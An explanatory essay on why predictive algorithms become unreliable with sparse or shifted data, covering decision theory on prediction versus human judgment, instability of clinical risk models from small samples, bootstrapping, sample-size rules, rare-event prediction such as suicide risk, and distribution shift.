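# Why predictive algorithms fail with little data, and why people must set their goals and weights

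## What a predictive algorithm does and what it needs from people

A predictive algorithm uses patterns found in past cases to estimate an unknown fact or a future outcome from the recorded features of a case. Banks use these algorithms to flag fraudulent card payments, hospitals use them to identify patients who may deteriorate, and employers use them to sort job applications. They tend to work well when there are many similar past cases and everyone agrees on what the prediction is for, but they become unreliable when there are few relevant past cases. Past cases, however many there are, also can't determine which outcomes matter or how much of one good thing to give up for another. The usual answer is that people must make up for both weaknesses.

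Many automated decisions involve no prediction. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) distinguishes software that applies an existing rule from software that develops a rule from historical examples. A computer that replaces a welfare official and follows the same policy is the first kind, and software that screens resumes is the second. Predictive algorithms are also the second kind, so it's possible that no one ever wrote down the rule and defended it.

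### How the algorithm learns

Suppose a hospital can send a nurse to visit only some patients at home in the week after they leave. It wants to visit those most likely to be back on the ward within a month. The training data for its algorithm are the records of, say, 20,000 earlier discharges and what happened to each patient afterwards. The features are the facts that staff recorded at discharge, such as age, diagnosis, number of admissions in the past year and whether the patient lives alone. The target is the recorded outcome that the builders want to predict, here an emergency readmission within 30 days.

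A very simple algorithm might start every patient at a score of −2.5, add 0.4 for each admission in the past year, and add 0.6 if the patient lives alone. It then turns the total, z, into a predicted probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A patient who lives alone and has had three admissions scores −0.7, which gives a probability of about 33 percent. A patient who lives with family and has had no admissions in the past year stays at −2.5, or about 8 percent. A neural network has thousands or billions of adjustable numbers instead of three, but for this task it would also output a probability.

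Training is the search for those numbers, and it needs a loss function, which is the penalty for wrong predictions that training minimises. A common penalty is −ln(p) for a patient who came back and −ln(1 − p) for a patient who did not, where p is the predicted probability of coming back. For a patient who came back, the penalty is about 0.1 if the prediction was 90 percent and 2.3 if it was 10 percent. The computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers to lower the average penalty over all 20,000 records, and stops when further changes no longer help.

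If one in five patients with similar records came back, the average penalty for that group is lowest at p = 0.2, where it is about 0.50, compared with 0.54 at p = 0.1 and 0.69 at p = 0.5. Training with this penalty therefore pushes the output towards the frequency in the records, which is why people can read the output as a probability. It also makes predictions less reliable when that frequency comes from only a few patients. If only a dozen of the 20,000 patients had some rare condition, the share who came back would be largely luck, and another dozen might have produced quite a different prediction (statisticians call this instability).

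The loss function gives the same penalty for missing a patient who came back for one night of observation as for missing a patient who came back to intensive care. It also leaves out what a visit costs, what else the nurse could have done that afternoon, and whether the patient wanted the visit.

### The four parts of a decision

*Prediction Machines* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), a book for managers, proposes that recent progress in artificial intelligence amounts to better and cheaper prediction. It uses "prediction" in the statistical sense of filling in missing information from information already at hand, so a diagnosis is a prediction just as a weather forecast is. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), a report for the Brookings Institution, lists prediction as one of four ingredients of a decision, along with data, judgment and action. At the hospital,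 the discharge records are the data and the 33 percent is the prediction. Somebody has to judge what an avoided readmission is worth compared with a nurse's afternoon. The visit is the action, and its result becomes a new record.

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) expresses the same division mathematically. A decision-maker chooses an action x, and the payoff u(x, θ) depends on that action and on θ, a state of the world that the decision-maker cannot yet see. A prediction changes the probabilities the decision-maker assigns to the possible states, and the best action is the one with the highest expected payoff under those probabilities. Textbook decision theory takes the payoff function u as given. The paper examines how people learn it, and uses the word judgment for the effort this takes.

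Their example is card fraud. A bank that knew for certain whether a payment was honest would only need to know that approving an honest payment is better than refusing it, and that refusing a fraudulent one is better than approving it. If the bank is unsure, it also has to know how bad it is to embarrass an honest customer by refusing a payment, compared with paying for a thief's purchase. Predictions are almost never certain, so in practice somebody always has to decide how good or bad each outcome is.

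### Why cheaper prediction can mean more judging

Economists argue that people have more to decide when machines take over prediction, because prediction and human judgment are complements, like goods that people use together. When bread gets cheaper, for example, people buy more butter. A hospital that can't tell its patients apart only has to decide whether to visit everybody or nobody. With a score for each patient, it has to decide whether a visit is worth it at 8 percent, at 33 percent, for a patient who lives alone, or for one who has asked to be left in peace.

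The 2019 model formalizes the argument, and invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose patients go home in one of two equally common conditions, and staff cannot tell which. A phone call is worth 6 in either condition. In each condition, a home visit is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and nobody has yet worked out which.

- With neither prediction nor judgment, a visit is worth 5 on average, so everyone gets a phone call, worth 6.
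- With prediction alone, staff know each patient's condition but still not what a visit would be worth in it. They go on phoning, and the value stays at 6.
- With judgment alone, staff know what a visit is worth in each condition but not which condition a patient has. They switch to visits only if visits are worth 10 in both, which has a one in four chance. The average is 7.
- With both, they visit wherever a visit is worth 10 and phone otherwise, for an average of 8.

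Judgment adds 1 without the algorithm and 2 with it. The algorithm adds nothing at all until someone has worked out the payoffs.

Cheaper prediction can raise the demand for judgment, but only within limits. The comparison above assumes that working out the payoffs takes no time, but in the model it does. The chapter's introduction describes prediction and judgment as complements so long as judgment is not too difficult, but its second proposition makes them substitutes once judgment is good enough. These statements are consistent if the two are complements only in a middle range of difficulty. Where payoffs are very hard to establish, nobody tries, with or without a prediction. Where they are very easy, staff without an algorithm would already have worked them out for both conditions, and a prediction saves them half the work. On the model's scale, where 1 means that people find the payoffs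 at once, the middle range for the numbers above runs from 0.75 to about 0.94.

People can sometimes do all the judging beforehand. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that if someone can define precisely which action should follow under which conditions, one judgment can cover a very large number of cases and the decision can be automated. Some diagnoses, for example, lead straight to a standard treatment. They name diabetes, depression and hypertension as conditions whose treatment depends on the particular patient's needs, so a person has to judge again with each new prediction. Fixing rules in advance concentrates power at the top of an organisation, while case-by-case judgment spreads it among the people who see the cases.

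### Two meanings of "judgment"

A doctor's "judgment" can be either an expert estimate or a value judgment. An expert estimate is a person's own prediction, such as her opinion that a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. It is the same type of output as the algorithm's and can be tested the same way, by checking whether the patient returns in that time. A value judgment is a decision about which outcomes are good or bad and by how much, such as her view that sparing an old man another night in hospital matters more than keeping to the visiting budget. No readmission record can show that a value judgment is correct. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), an article on military automation, illustrates the difference with an umbrella. A forecasting system can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you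 mind carrying it.

A person can be bad at estimating and still be the right one to make the value judgment. The patient with the 33 percent score may be sure that she will be fine, put her chance of coming back at one in fifty, and be badly wrong. The hospital has good reason to prefer the algorithm's figure to hers, but her error is no reason for somebody else to decide whether she runs the risk or has a stranger in her home. Similarly, the members of the hospital's board might do no better than chance at guessing which patients will return, but dividing a limited number of visits among patients is their job because they answer for the budget and for the patients who go without. Someone on the ward who forecast very well would not gain the board's authority by doing so.

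The economists' technical term, "judgment", does not fully separate the two meanings. In the umbrella case it refers to values. But *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) models judgment as the ability to notice hidden costs and hidden opportunities that change what an action would bring. It finds that better prediction makes noticing hidden costs more valuable and noticing hidden opportunities less valuable, because a good prediction makes people readier to take the risky action, after which only bad news can change their minds. A nurse who remembers that a patient's dog bites is contributing a fact about a hidden cost. In the medical example in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025), "payoff judgment" is a physician's ability to find a treatment for the diagnosed condition, which is clinical knowledge. The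 paper also concludes that better tools do not always make that ability more valuable.

When an economist writes that AI makes human judgment more important, the claim depends on which kind of judgment they mean. A person may know something that a database lacks, but someone could add that information to the database, and the person would then lose the advantage.

### Goldfarb and Lindsay's table

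Goldfarb and Lindsay apply the scheme to war, sorting tasks by whether data are plentiful or sparse and whether the judgment is defined or difficult. Judgment is defined when people can state the goal clearly in advance, and difficult when the goal is ambiguous or morally contested, or changes as events unfold. They assess each combination and give a military example.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
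|---|---|---|
| Defined judgment | Automation advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation risk (targeting error) |
| Difficult judgment | Human-machine teaming (intelligence and planning) | Human advantage (strategy and command) |

Logistics suits automation because peacetime bureaucracy provides orderly records and agreed aims. In strategy and command, information is poor and people disagree about their aims, so Goldfarb and Lindsay leave those tasks to people. Intelligence work has plenty of data, but the data are hard to interpret and may become irrelevant when the mission changes. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to assist with this work, but only with considerable human effort to guide and check them.

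The automation-risk cell is the most alarming of the four. A weapon may have a clear instruction to fire on enemy vehicles but too few reliable examples of what those vehicles look like in the local terrain and weather. It may then fire on civilians or its own side, yet the clear instruction makes it tempting to leave the weapon unsupervised. Armed forces already use AI in targeting, though people remain in charge of the decision. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of how future officers and members of the public respond to algorithmic advice on targets, notes that the United States has used decision-support systems to speed up targeting in its war against Iran.

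The table rests on argument rather than measurement. Goldfarb and Lindsay did not score a sample of military tasks for data and difficulty and then check how well automation had worked in each. They give no threshold at which sparse data become plentiful, and they phrase their conclusions as expectations. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* explains the reasoning through eight conditions that favour machine learning, including large sets of worked examples, clear feedback on well-defined goals, and a pattern that does not change quickly. It argues that war complicates all eight, but supports this mostly with Clausewitz and historical examples. It also grants that military systems do work where organisations have made a problem stable. This suggests that people partly determine a task's place in the table, as when an army standardises its supply forms and so moves a task towards the left-hand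 column.

The reasoning behind the right-hand column also has a gap. Sparse data hamper generals as well as algorithms, since generals have also seen few wars. Calling strategy a human advantage assumes both that commanders know something useful that the data lack and that commanders, or the governments above them, are the proper people to set the aims. Either could be true without the other. The economic models don't settle the matter because they assume part of the answer. The 2019 chapter explicitly assumes that only humans can do judgment, and in a 2025 interview, Euchner and Agrawal's *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal still maintained that only people can weigh values and trade-offs.

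That leaves two claims to test, and they need different evidence. The first is that when past cases are few or unlike the current one, someone who understands the situation must supply the missing knowledge by correcting or replacing the algorithm's estimate. This claim is about skill, and it fails wherever a better model, or one trained on other data, predicts as well as the person does. The second is that people must supply the goals and the weights, which are numbers that set how much of one goal to give up for another. This claim also involves skill, since people can set goals carelessly, but it depends too on who has the authority to decide for the patient or answer for the budget. A more accurate algorithm would not by itself refute it.

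## Too few cases: why predictions become unstable

Data are scarce when there are few cases relative to the number of things a model (a predictive algorithm after training) must estimate, so even a very large dataset can be too small. The hospital's 20,000 discharge records are enough to estimate what share of all patients come back within a month, but not to estimate that share for the dozen patients with a rare condition.

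### Sampling error

Suppose 7 percent of heart-attack patients die within 30 days, and a researcher estimates this rate from a random sample. The share of deaths in the sample will typically differ from the true rate by about the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of patients in the sample. For p = 0.07, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points with 40,830 patients, 1.1 with 500 and 5.7 with 20. Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many patients.

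An error of 5.7 percentage points on a rate of 7 percent makes the estimate nearly useless. About 23 percent of random groups of 20 would contain no deaths, and about 16 percent would contain three or more, giving an estimated death rate of at least 15 percent. A doctor who has treated 20 such patients and estimates the risk only from their outcomes would face the same error.

A predictive algorithm must estimate different risks for different patients, which is harder than estimating a single rate. Five yes-or-no features divide patients into 32 groups. If 500 patients were spread evenly across those groups, each would have about 16 patients and one death. Including age would divide the groups further.

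### Bias, variance and overfitting

Logistic regression, the type of formula in the readmission example, avoids estimating each group separately. It assumes that each feature adds a fixed amount to the score whatever the patient's other features are, so it can use all 500 patients to estimate each amount. If that assumption is wrong, for example because a fast heartbeat is far more dangerous in old patients than simple addition implies, its predictions for those patients will be systematically wrong however many records the hospital collects. Statisticians call this kind of error bias.

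Variance is how much the prediction for one patient would change from one training sample to another. A more flexible method can have less bias, but it usually has more variance because it has more numbers to estimate from the same cases. The expected squared error of a prediction is the bias squared, plus the variance, plus the error from irreducible uncertainty, which is the part of the outcome that the features cannot predict.

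High variance goes together with overfitting, in which a model reproduces accidents of its training data. Fitting a coincidence lowers the training error just as fitting a real pattern does. If none of the dozen patients with the rare condition came back, a flexible enough model will estimate their risk as close to zero. This fits the old records better but makes the prediction for the next such patient worse.

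### One model from 40,830 patients and another from 500

Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, showed how unstable predictions can become with few cases. They used the records of 40,830 heart-attack patients from the GUSTO-I trial, 2,851 of whom (7 percent) had died within 30 days. They fitted a logistic regression that estimated the risk of death using eight features: sex, age, high blood pressure, low blood pressure, systolic pressure, a fast heartbeat, a previous heart attack and a sign on the electrocardiogram. Then they used the same method and features to build a second model from a random 500 of these patients, 35 of whom had died.

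To estimate how much each prediction depended on which patients happened to be in the sample, the researchers refitted the models many times on resampled data (500 times for the full dataset). With the full data, the refitted models gave a patient whose original predicted risk was 20 percent a risk between 15 and 25 percent. With a sample of 500 patients, the range for such a patient was about 0 to 80 percent. On average across all patients, the refitted predictions differed from the original ones by 0.28 percentage points in the full data and 2.3 points in the small sample. The latter is about a third of the average patient's risk, which was 7 percent.

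Extreme results from refitted models widen a range like 0 to 80 percent. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025), Riley, Collins and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,000 refitted models and reported the middle 95 percent of the results, which leaves out the extremes. One patient, whose risk the small-sample model estimated at 24 percent, still had a range of about 8 to 58 percent.

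Anyone judging the two models by the c-statistic, the usual accuracy measure, might have preferred the small-sample model, which scored 0.82 against 0.80 for the full-data model. The c-statistic is calculated from every possible pair of one patient who died and one who survived. It is the share of pairs in which the patient who died had the higher predicted risk, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The small-sample model may have scored higher because models tend to do better on the patients they learned from than on new ones.

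The c-statistic did not reveal the instability because it averages over all pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. A sample with 35 deaths and 465 survivors has 16,275 such pairs, so large errors for a few patients hardly change the average. The c-statistic also depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every patient's predicted risk would not change it. When Riley and colleagues applied the refitted small-sample models to the original 500 patients, 95 percent of the c-statistics fell between 0.77 and 0.82.

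Training methods with similar c-statistics can still give the same patient very different risks. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, used five methods on data from 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. The c-statistics ranged from 0.81 to 0.84, yet one patient's predicted risk was 36 percent with logistic regression and 3 percent with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. Sample size was not the cause here. Some of the methods gave risks that were systematically too high or too low, which the c-statistic does not detect because it measures only how well patients are ranked by risk.

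### Checking a model by bootstrapping

Researchers with only 500 patients usually can't draw new samples from the population to see how their model would have changed. Instead, they can use bootstrapping, which means treating their own sample as the population and drawing new samples from it. Riley and Collins (2023) describe the procedure in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*. For a sample of 500, it works as follows:

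1. Build the model in the usual way and store its prediction for each patient.
2. Draw 500 patients at random from the same 500, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some patients will turn up two or three times, and about 37 percent will not turn up at all.
3. Build a new model from this resampled group, repeating every step of the original work, including any selection of features and tuning of settings.
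4. Use the new model to predict the risk of each of the original 500 patients.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.
6. Compare each patient's new predictions with the original one.

The comparison can be a plot or a number. If p is a patient's original prediction and p₁ to p_B are the predictions from B new models, the mean absolute prediction error is the average of |p_b − p| over all B models. Suppose a patient's original prediction is 20 percent and four new models give 5, 15, 30 and 50 percent. The differences are 15, 5, 10 and 30 points, so the average is 15. If doctors treat everyone at or above 10 percent, the model that gives 5 percent would also have changed this patient's treatment. In the heart-attack sample of 500, some patients with an original prediction of 20 percent had a 15 to 20 percent chance that another model would put them below a 10 percent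 threshold.

Bootstrapping can't produce a type of patient who was missing from the original 500, so it may understate the instability when the sample is small or unrepresentative. It also covers only the population that the sample came from, so a model for another country needs a test on patients from that country. Finally, it keeps the builders' choices fixed, although another team might have picked different features or a different method.

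### Training methods that reduce variance

Builders can limit overfitting by penalizing large coefficients, which are the amounts that each feature adds to the score. The lasso, a common version of this penalty, shrinks coefficients towards zero and drops some features, which adds a little bias but reduces variance. Both of the heart-attack models above already used it. To test how much it helps, Riley and Collins took data on 752 heart-attack patients, 53 of whom died, and added 20 columns of random numbers to seven real features. With all 27 in the formula, patients with an original estimate of 30 percent had a 95 percent range of about 5 to 70 percent. The lasso narrowed this to about 10 to 60 percent, but it kept some of the random columns and dropped some of the real features, and the selection changed from one refit to the next.

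Another approach is to average many models, each trained on a different resampling of the data, as random forests do with decision trees. On the same 752 patients with the seven real features, a random forest with the software's default settings had an average instability of 4.7 points, and patients predicted at 10 percent could get anything from 0 to 50 percent when the model was refit. Limiting the depth of the trees cut the average instability to 1.9 points, about the same as the lasso. Averaging also leaves doctors with many models instead of one formula they can read. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) tries to avoid that problem by using bootstrap samples while training a single model.

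More flexible models tend to give less stable predictions. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) simulated patients whose true risks they knew, then trained logistic regression and a neural network with 33,841 adjustable numbers 100 times each. With 500 training cases, the middle 95 percent of predictions for patients with a true risk between 40 and 50 percent spanned 26 percentage points for logistic regression and 49 for the neural network, even though both classified about 73 percent of cases correctly. With 5,000 training cases, the spans fell to 8 and 15 points.

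They also retrained the network on the same 500 cases, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting numbers and the order in which training goes through the records. This alone spread the predictions over about 14 points, so a patient could get a different answer because of a setting that has nothing to do with any patient. Miller and Blume call the effect comparable to that of drawing new training data, although in this group of patients it was less than a third as large.

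### How many cases are enough

The stability of predictions usually depends most on the number of events, meaning patients who had the outcome. The small heart-attack sample had 465 survivors but only 35 deaths, and adding only survivors would have helped little. An old rule of thumb is therefore to have at least ten events per predictor, or more exactly per coefficient. *Predicting ICU Delirium with a Regularized Logistic Regression Model* traces the rule to Peduzzi and colleagues, who found that logistic regression became increasingly unreliable below about ten, but warns against treating the figure as absolute.

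Newer criteria set a minimum sample size for each project. The sample must be large enough to estimate the overall risk precisely, limit overfitting of the coefficients, and keep the model's apparent fit close to its fit in new patients. The minimum for the first requirement comes from the standard error. If half of all patients have the outcome, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence requires 1.96 × √(0.25/n) ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least 385. The minimums for the other two depend on the number of coefficients and on how well the features predict the outcome.

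Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) work through two cases in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*. A model of foot ulcers with three coefficients and an outcome rate of 5.9 percent needs at least 453 patients, 27 of whom would have ulcers. A model of acute kidney injury with nine coefficients and an outcome rate of 17.4 percent needs 511 patients, with 89 events. Both minimums amount to nine or ten events per coefficient. The heart-attack model needed about seven events per coefficient. It had about four in the small sample and 356 in the full data.

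These minimums protect a model's performance across the population, but its predictions for individuals can remain unstable even with samples well above them. In a simulation by Riley and Collins, the average risk in the population was 50 percent. Most models trained on 100 patients estimated this average to within 8 points, but their predictions for a patient whose true risk was about 50 percent ranged from 14 to 85 percent. At the calculated minimum of 385 patients, the average error had stabilized, but predictions for individuals still varied widely. Even with 5,000 patients, the prediction for a patient with a true risk of about 50 percent could be off by about 10 points in either direction.

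In *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020) could measure instability without bootstrapping because they had British health records for millions of people. They drew 1,000 samples of each size, trained a model on each sample to predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and applied all the models to the same patients. British guidelines made people eligible for statins at a risk of 10 percent. The table shows the results for patients whose risk was 14 to 15 percent according to a model trained on the whole population. The ranges are for women, and those for men were slightly narrower.

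| Size of training sample | Range of the middle 90 percent of estimates | Chance of an estimate below 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,400 (calculated minimum) | 21.9 points | 27 percent |
| About 2,300 to 3,000 (ten events per predictor) | 14.5 points | 16 percent |
| 10,000 | 7.9 points | 2.5 percent |
| 100,000 | 2.4 points | Under 0.01 percent |

Several cardiovascular models in use at the time came from samples of roughly 10,000 people or fewer, though none came from a sample as small as 1,400. At a sample size of 10,000, keeping only the third of models with the best c-statistics narrowed the ranges by less than a fifth.

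A sample size that gives good results on average can still produce a poor model for a team that has only one sample. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) proposes requiring an 80 percent chance of acceptable performance. This takes substantially larger samples when there are fewer than about ten predictors. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, extend the calculation to any training method by simulating thousands of models in advance. Model builders choose the target, such as a 90 percent chance that the average error stays below 5 points. However, the review *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* finds that datasets for cancer models are often too small and that researchers rarely justify their size.

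### Small groups in large datasets

A dataset that is large enough overall can still be too small to give precise predictions for some groups of patients. The kidney-injury model needed at least 511 patients, and the dataset had 795. Riley and colleagues calculated how wide the 95 percent uncertainty intervals around individual risks would be for a model built from this dataset. The average width was 13 percentage points for White patients, 24 for Black patients, 29 for Hispanic patients and 35 for Asian patients. The average chance of being on the wrong side of the decision threshold was 10 percent for White patients and 19 percent for Asian patients.

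Sampling error explains much of this instability. If 20 of the 40,830 heart-attack patients shared some rare condition and died at the usual rate, a death rate estimated from those 20 alone would have a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. A model can also use data from the other 40,810 patients by assuming that age or blood pressure affects everyone's risk in the same way. This lowers the variance but introduces bias if the assumption is false for the smaller group. Estimating the group separately avoids that bias but leaves the variance high.

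The pooled cohort equations, which American heart associations recommended in 2013 for guiding the prevention of heart disease, were developed using data from 9,098 white women and 11,240 white men, but only 2,641 African-American women and 1,647 African-American men. Based on figures from Pate and colleagues, even the larger groups are small enough to make individual risk estimates noticeably unstable. A bootstrap check can show how stability differs between groups if researchers report its results for each group as well as for everyone together.

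### Showing the uncertainty to doctors and patients

Most medical risk calculators give a single number, but CRASH, a tool for patients with a brain injury, also gives an interval. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it estimates a 59 percent risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95 percent interval from 47.7 to 69.3 percent. Riley and colleagues argue in their 2025 article that developers of other models should also report the uncertainty of each estimate. A doctor can act on this interval because every value in it is high, whereas an interval from 8 to 89 percent would be a reason to look for better information. Riley and colleagues add that intervals would help regulators and guideline writers decide whether to endorse a model, and would reveal groups for whom it is unreliable.

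Accounting for uncertainty can even change the estimate itself. In one example, a man has decided to have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 5 percent. The fitted formula gives 5.1 percent. The average over all the bootstrap models is lower, at 4.7 percent, because the distribution of plausible risks is lopsided. By that estimate, he would not have the biopsy. Such reversals are most likely when the estimate is close to the threshold.

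Members of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, wanted to know how uncertain their predictions were. One recalled a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable the figure could have been. This person thought that knowing the interval around it might have led to a different treatment. They said it was "ethically mandatory" to tell patients about the uncertainty, but accepted that some families would rather not know.

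There are serious objections to showing every patient an interval. A single risk is already hard to explain. A 30 percent risk of death within five years means that about 30 of 100 similar people will die, and nobody knows which ones. A range around the 30 percent adds a second kind of uncertainty. It may also make patients anxious or reduce their trust in the doctor, so an international group that sets standards for patient decision aids advises caution. There is also an objection from decision theory. If someone must choose now and can learn nothing more, the best choice depends on the average risk, not on the interval's width. The width matters when they could wait, order another test or ignore the model.

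Riley and colleagues accept much of this and do not recommend showing intervals to patients by default. Their argument is strongest for the people who build, approve and use the models, because they need to know when an estimate is based on little data. Patients may make different decisions when given the same interval. If the estimated cancer risk is 0.5 percent, with an interval from 0.1 to 10 percent, an 85-year-old with several other illnesses might reasonably decline a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old man might want more tests.

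### Can an unstable model still do good on average?

The evidence partly supports the argument that a health service cares about results across the population, and that a model can improve those results even if many individual predictions would have differed with another sample. Pate and colleagues calculated each model's net benefit, which is the number of people correctly selected for treatment, minus a fraction of those selected needlessly, divided by the number assessed. For women, the median was 0.020 with the smallest training samples and 0.022 with the largest, equivalent to correctly treating 20 and 22 women in every 1,000 with no needless treatment. But with the same small samples, predictions for women at 14 to 15 percent risk had a range of almost 22 percentage points.

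Net benefit can change little despite prediction errors because many errors do not change what anyone does. If doctors treat everyone whose estimated risk is above 10 percent, they will treat a patient whether the estimate is 30 or 90 percent. Miller and Blume found this pattern in the heart-attack data, where the neural network's predictions varied most among high-risk patients, far above the threshold of about 7 percent. Some errors near a threshold also do little harm, since a person whose risk is 9.9 percent would gain almost as much from treatment as one at 10.1 percent.

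However, the reply depends on the threshold. Riley and Collins built a model from 300 heart-attack patients, 21 of whom died, and calculated the net benefit of its bootstrap versions. At thresholds up to 20 percent, all of them did better than treating nobody. Between 30 and 50 percent, some did better and others did worse, so the builders could not have known whether using the model would help or harm. An average can also hide a loss to a small group whose predictions are the least stable.

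Instability matters most when a patient wants to know her own risk rather than the population's. A hospital could reasonably use a somewhat unstable model to decide whom to invite for a check-up, but still decline to quote its figures to someone choosing between an operation and waiting.

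## Rare events, changed conditions and missing information

Even with millions of records, an algorithm can fail to make useful predictions. The outcome may be so rare that nearly all alarms are false. Conditions may have changed since people collected the records, or the records may leave out whatever decides the outcome. More records of the same kind do little to solve these problems, but a different kind of data sometimes helps.

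### Rare events

Suppose 1 in 1,000 people will have some outcome, and a tool is right about 90 percent of those who will have it and 90 percent of those who won't. Out of 100,000 people, 100 will have the outcome, and the tool flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 99,900, which is 9,990 people. Only 90 of the 10,080 people flagged, or about 0.9 percent, will have the outcome.

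This last figure is the positive predictive value. It depends on the tool's sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags), its specificity (the share of other people it correctly leaves unflagged) and the base rate (how common the outcome is):

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The reason is easier to see with odds. Before anyone uses the tool, the odds that a person is a true case are 1 to 999. The tool flags 90 percent of true cases and 10 percent of other people, so a flag multiplies the odds by nine, to 1 to 111. Doctors call this multiplier the likelihood ratio. The flag is informative, but the risk remains small because it was so low to begin with. If the outcome affected 1 in 10 people, half of the flags from the same tool would be correct.

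Overall accuracy hides the problem. This tool classifies 90 percent of people correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would classify 99.9 percent correctly while missing every real case.

More records help with training, because a dataset of 100,000 people contains only 100 cases, and a model trained on it may be as unstable as one trained on a much smaller dataset. But at the error rates assumed above, only 0.9 percent of the flagged people are true cases, and a million more records would only make that estimate more precise. For half of the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the tool could wrongly flag only 90 of the 99,900 people who are not cases, a specificity of about 99.9 percent. That would take features that separate the two groups far better. The alternative is to use the tool only where the outcome is more common.

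Researchers who try to predict suicide have had plenty of records. The 2025 review *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* combined 53 studies. These covered over 35 million patient records and almost 250,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, according to Scimex's *Algorithms aren't very good at identifying people at high risk of suicide*. The algorithms scored well on the area under the curve (the c-statistic), but they classified as low risk more than half of the people who later harmed themselves again or died by suicide. The positive predictive value was 6 percent for suicide and 16 to 17 percent for self-harm.

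The review also calculated the positive predictive value that a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the algorithms achieved, would give in different populations. It would be 0.1 percent where suicidal behaviour is rare, 17 percent at a medium rate and 66 percent at a high one. These figures imply base rates of about 1 in 10,000, 2 percent and 16 percent. The review concludes that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and recommends assessing the needs of every patient treated in hospital for self-harm.

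Doctors often have to decide whether a patient is in danger tonight or this week. Predictions over such short periods produce more false alarms for each correct one, because fewer people die in a day than in a year. *Suicide risk assessment* models this for patients who have recently left psychiatric hospital, and finds about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction over a year, but 4,600 or more over a single day.

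Better features may improve these predictions. *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (FAS Current, 2026) reports that Matthew Nock's team at Harvard used smartphones to survey high-risk adults and adolescents in real time, and predicted 75 percent of suicide attempts in the week before they happened. The team collected fresh information close to the event, from people with a high base rate, and both changes should raise the share of alarms that are correct. But 75 percent is the system's sensitivity, and its usefulness also depends on how many of its alarms are false. If 1 in 100 participants attempted suicide in a given week and the system wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others, 93 percent of its alarms would be false. That might be acceptable if the response to an alarm were a phone call, but not if it were confinement in a locked ward.

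### Changed conditions

Algorithms learn from past cases, so their predictions are reliable only if new cases resemble the old ones. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. It may be that only the mix of cases changes, as when a hospital starts admitting older patients, or the link between features and outcome may change, so that a new patient with the same record as an earlier one has a different risk.

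Narayanan and Salganik (2020), in *Limits to prediction*, an introduction to a Princeton course, give influenza as an example of changed conditions. Models built on data from before 2020 may need adjusting because COVID-19 changed how people respond to epidemics. Predicting which stars will explode doesn't have this problem, they note, because the way stars behave doesn't change on a human timescale.

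More old records can't correct for such a change. Suppose the readmission algorithm correctly learned that 33 percent of patients who live alone and have had three admissions come back within a month. The hospital then starts sending patients home two days earlier, and the rate for this group rises to 45 percent. Even with unlimited old records, the algorithm's estimate would be 12 percentage points too low. An estimate from just 18 recent patients of this kind would be about as accurate, with a standard error of slightly under 12 points. The hospital needs recent data, and it has to rely on something else until enough patients have gone home under the new policy.

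The cases an algorithm is used on can also differ from its training data from the first day. A university that wants to predict applicants' grades has records only for the applicants it admitted, who were unusual in ways that its admissions staff thought important. Admitting more students by the same criteria would not show how the rejected applicants would have done.

In other cases, using the algorithm causes the shift. Narayanan and Salganik describe a bank that charges a higher interest rate to borrowers with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. At the hospital, a high score could instead make readmission less likely by prompting visits from nurses. The new records would then show that patients with high scores rarely come back. An algorithm retrained on those records without information about the visits would give such patients low scores, and they would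 lose the visits that had prevented their readmission.

#### COVID-19 models

A new disease is an extreme case of changed conditions. At the start of 2020, hospitals had almost no past COVID-19 patients to learn from, yet researchers soon produced hundreds of prognostic models, which estimate how a patient's illness will develop. Riley and colleagues cite a review that rated 545 of 606 such models (90 percent) at high risk of bias. This rating means that a model's reported accuracy is probably too high and its risk estimates probably don't match what happens to patients, because of how researchers built or tested it.

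The reviewers rated how researchers had built and tested the models, not how well the models worked on hospital wards, so 90 percent is not the failure rate of algorithms faced with a new disease. Riley and colleagues add that most published medical prediction models are unfit for clinical use, and blame small samples, unsuitable techniques and too little testing on new patients. Only the small samples follow naturally from a disease being new, though teams could have pooled their patient data, and better practice could have prevented much of the rest.

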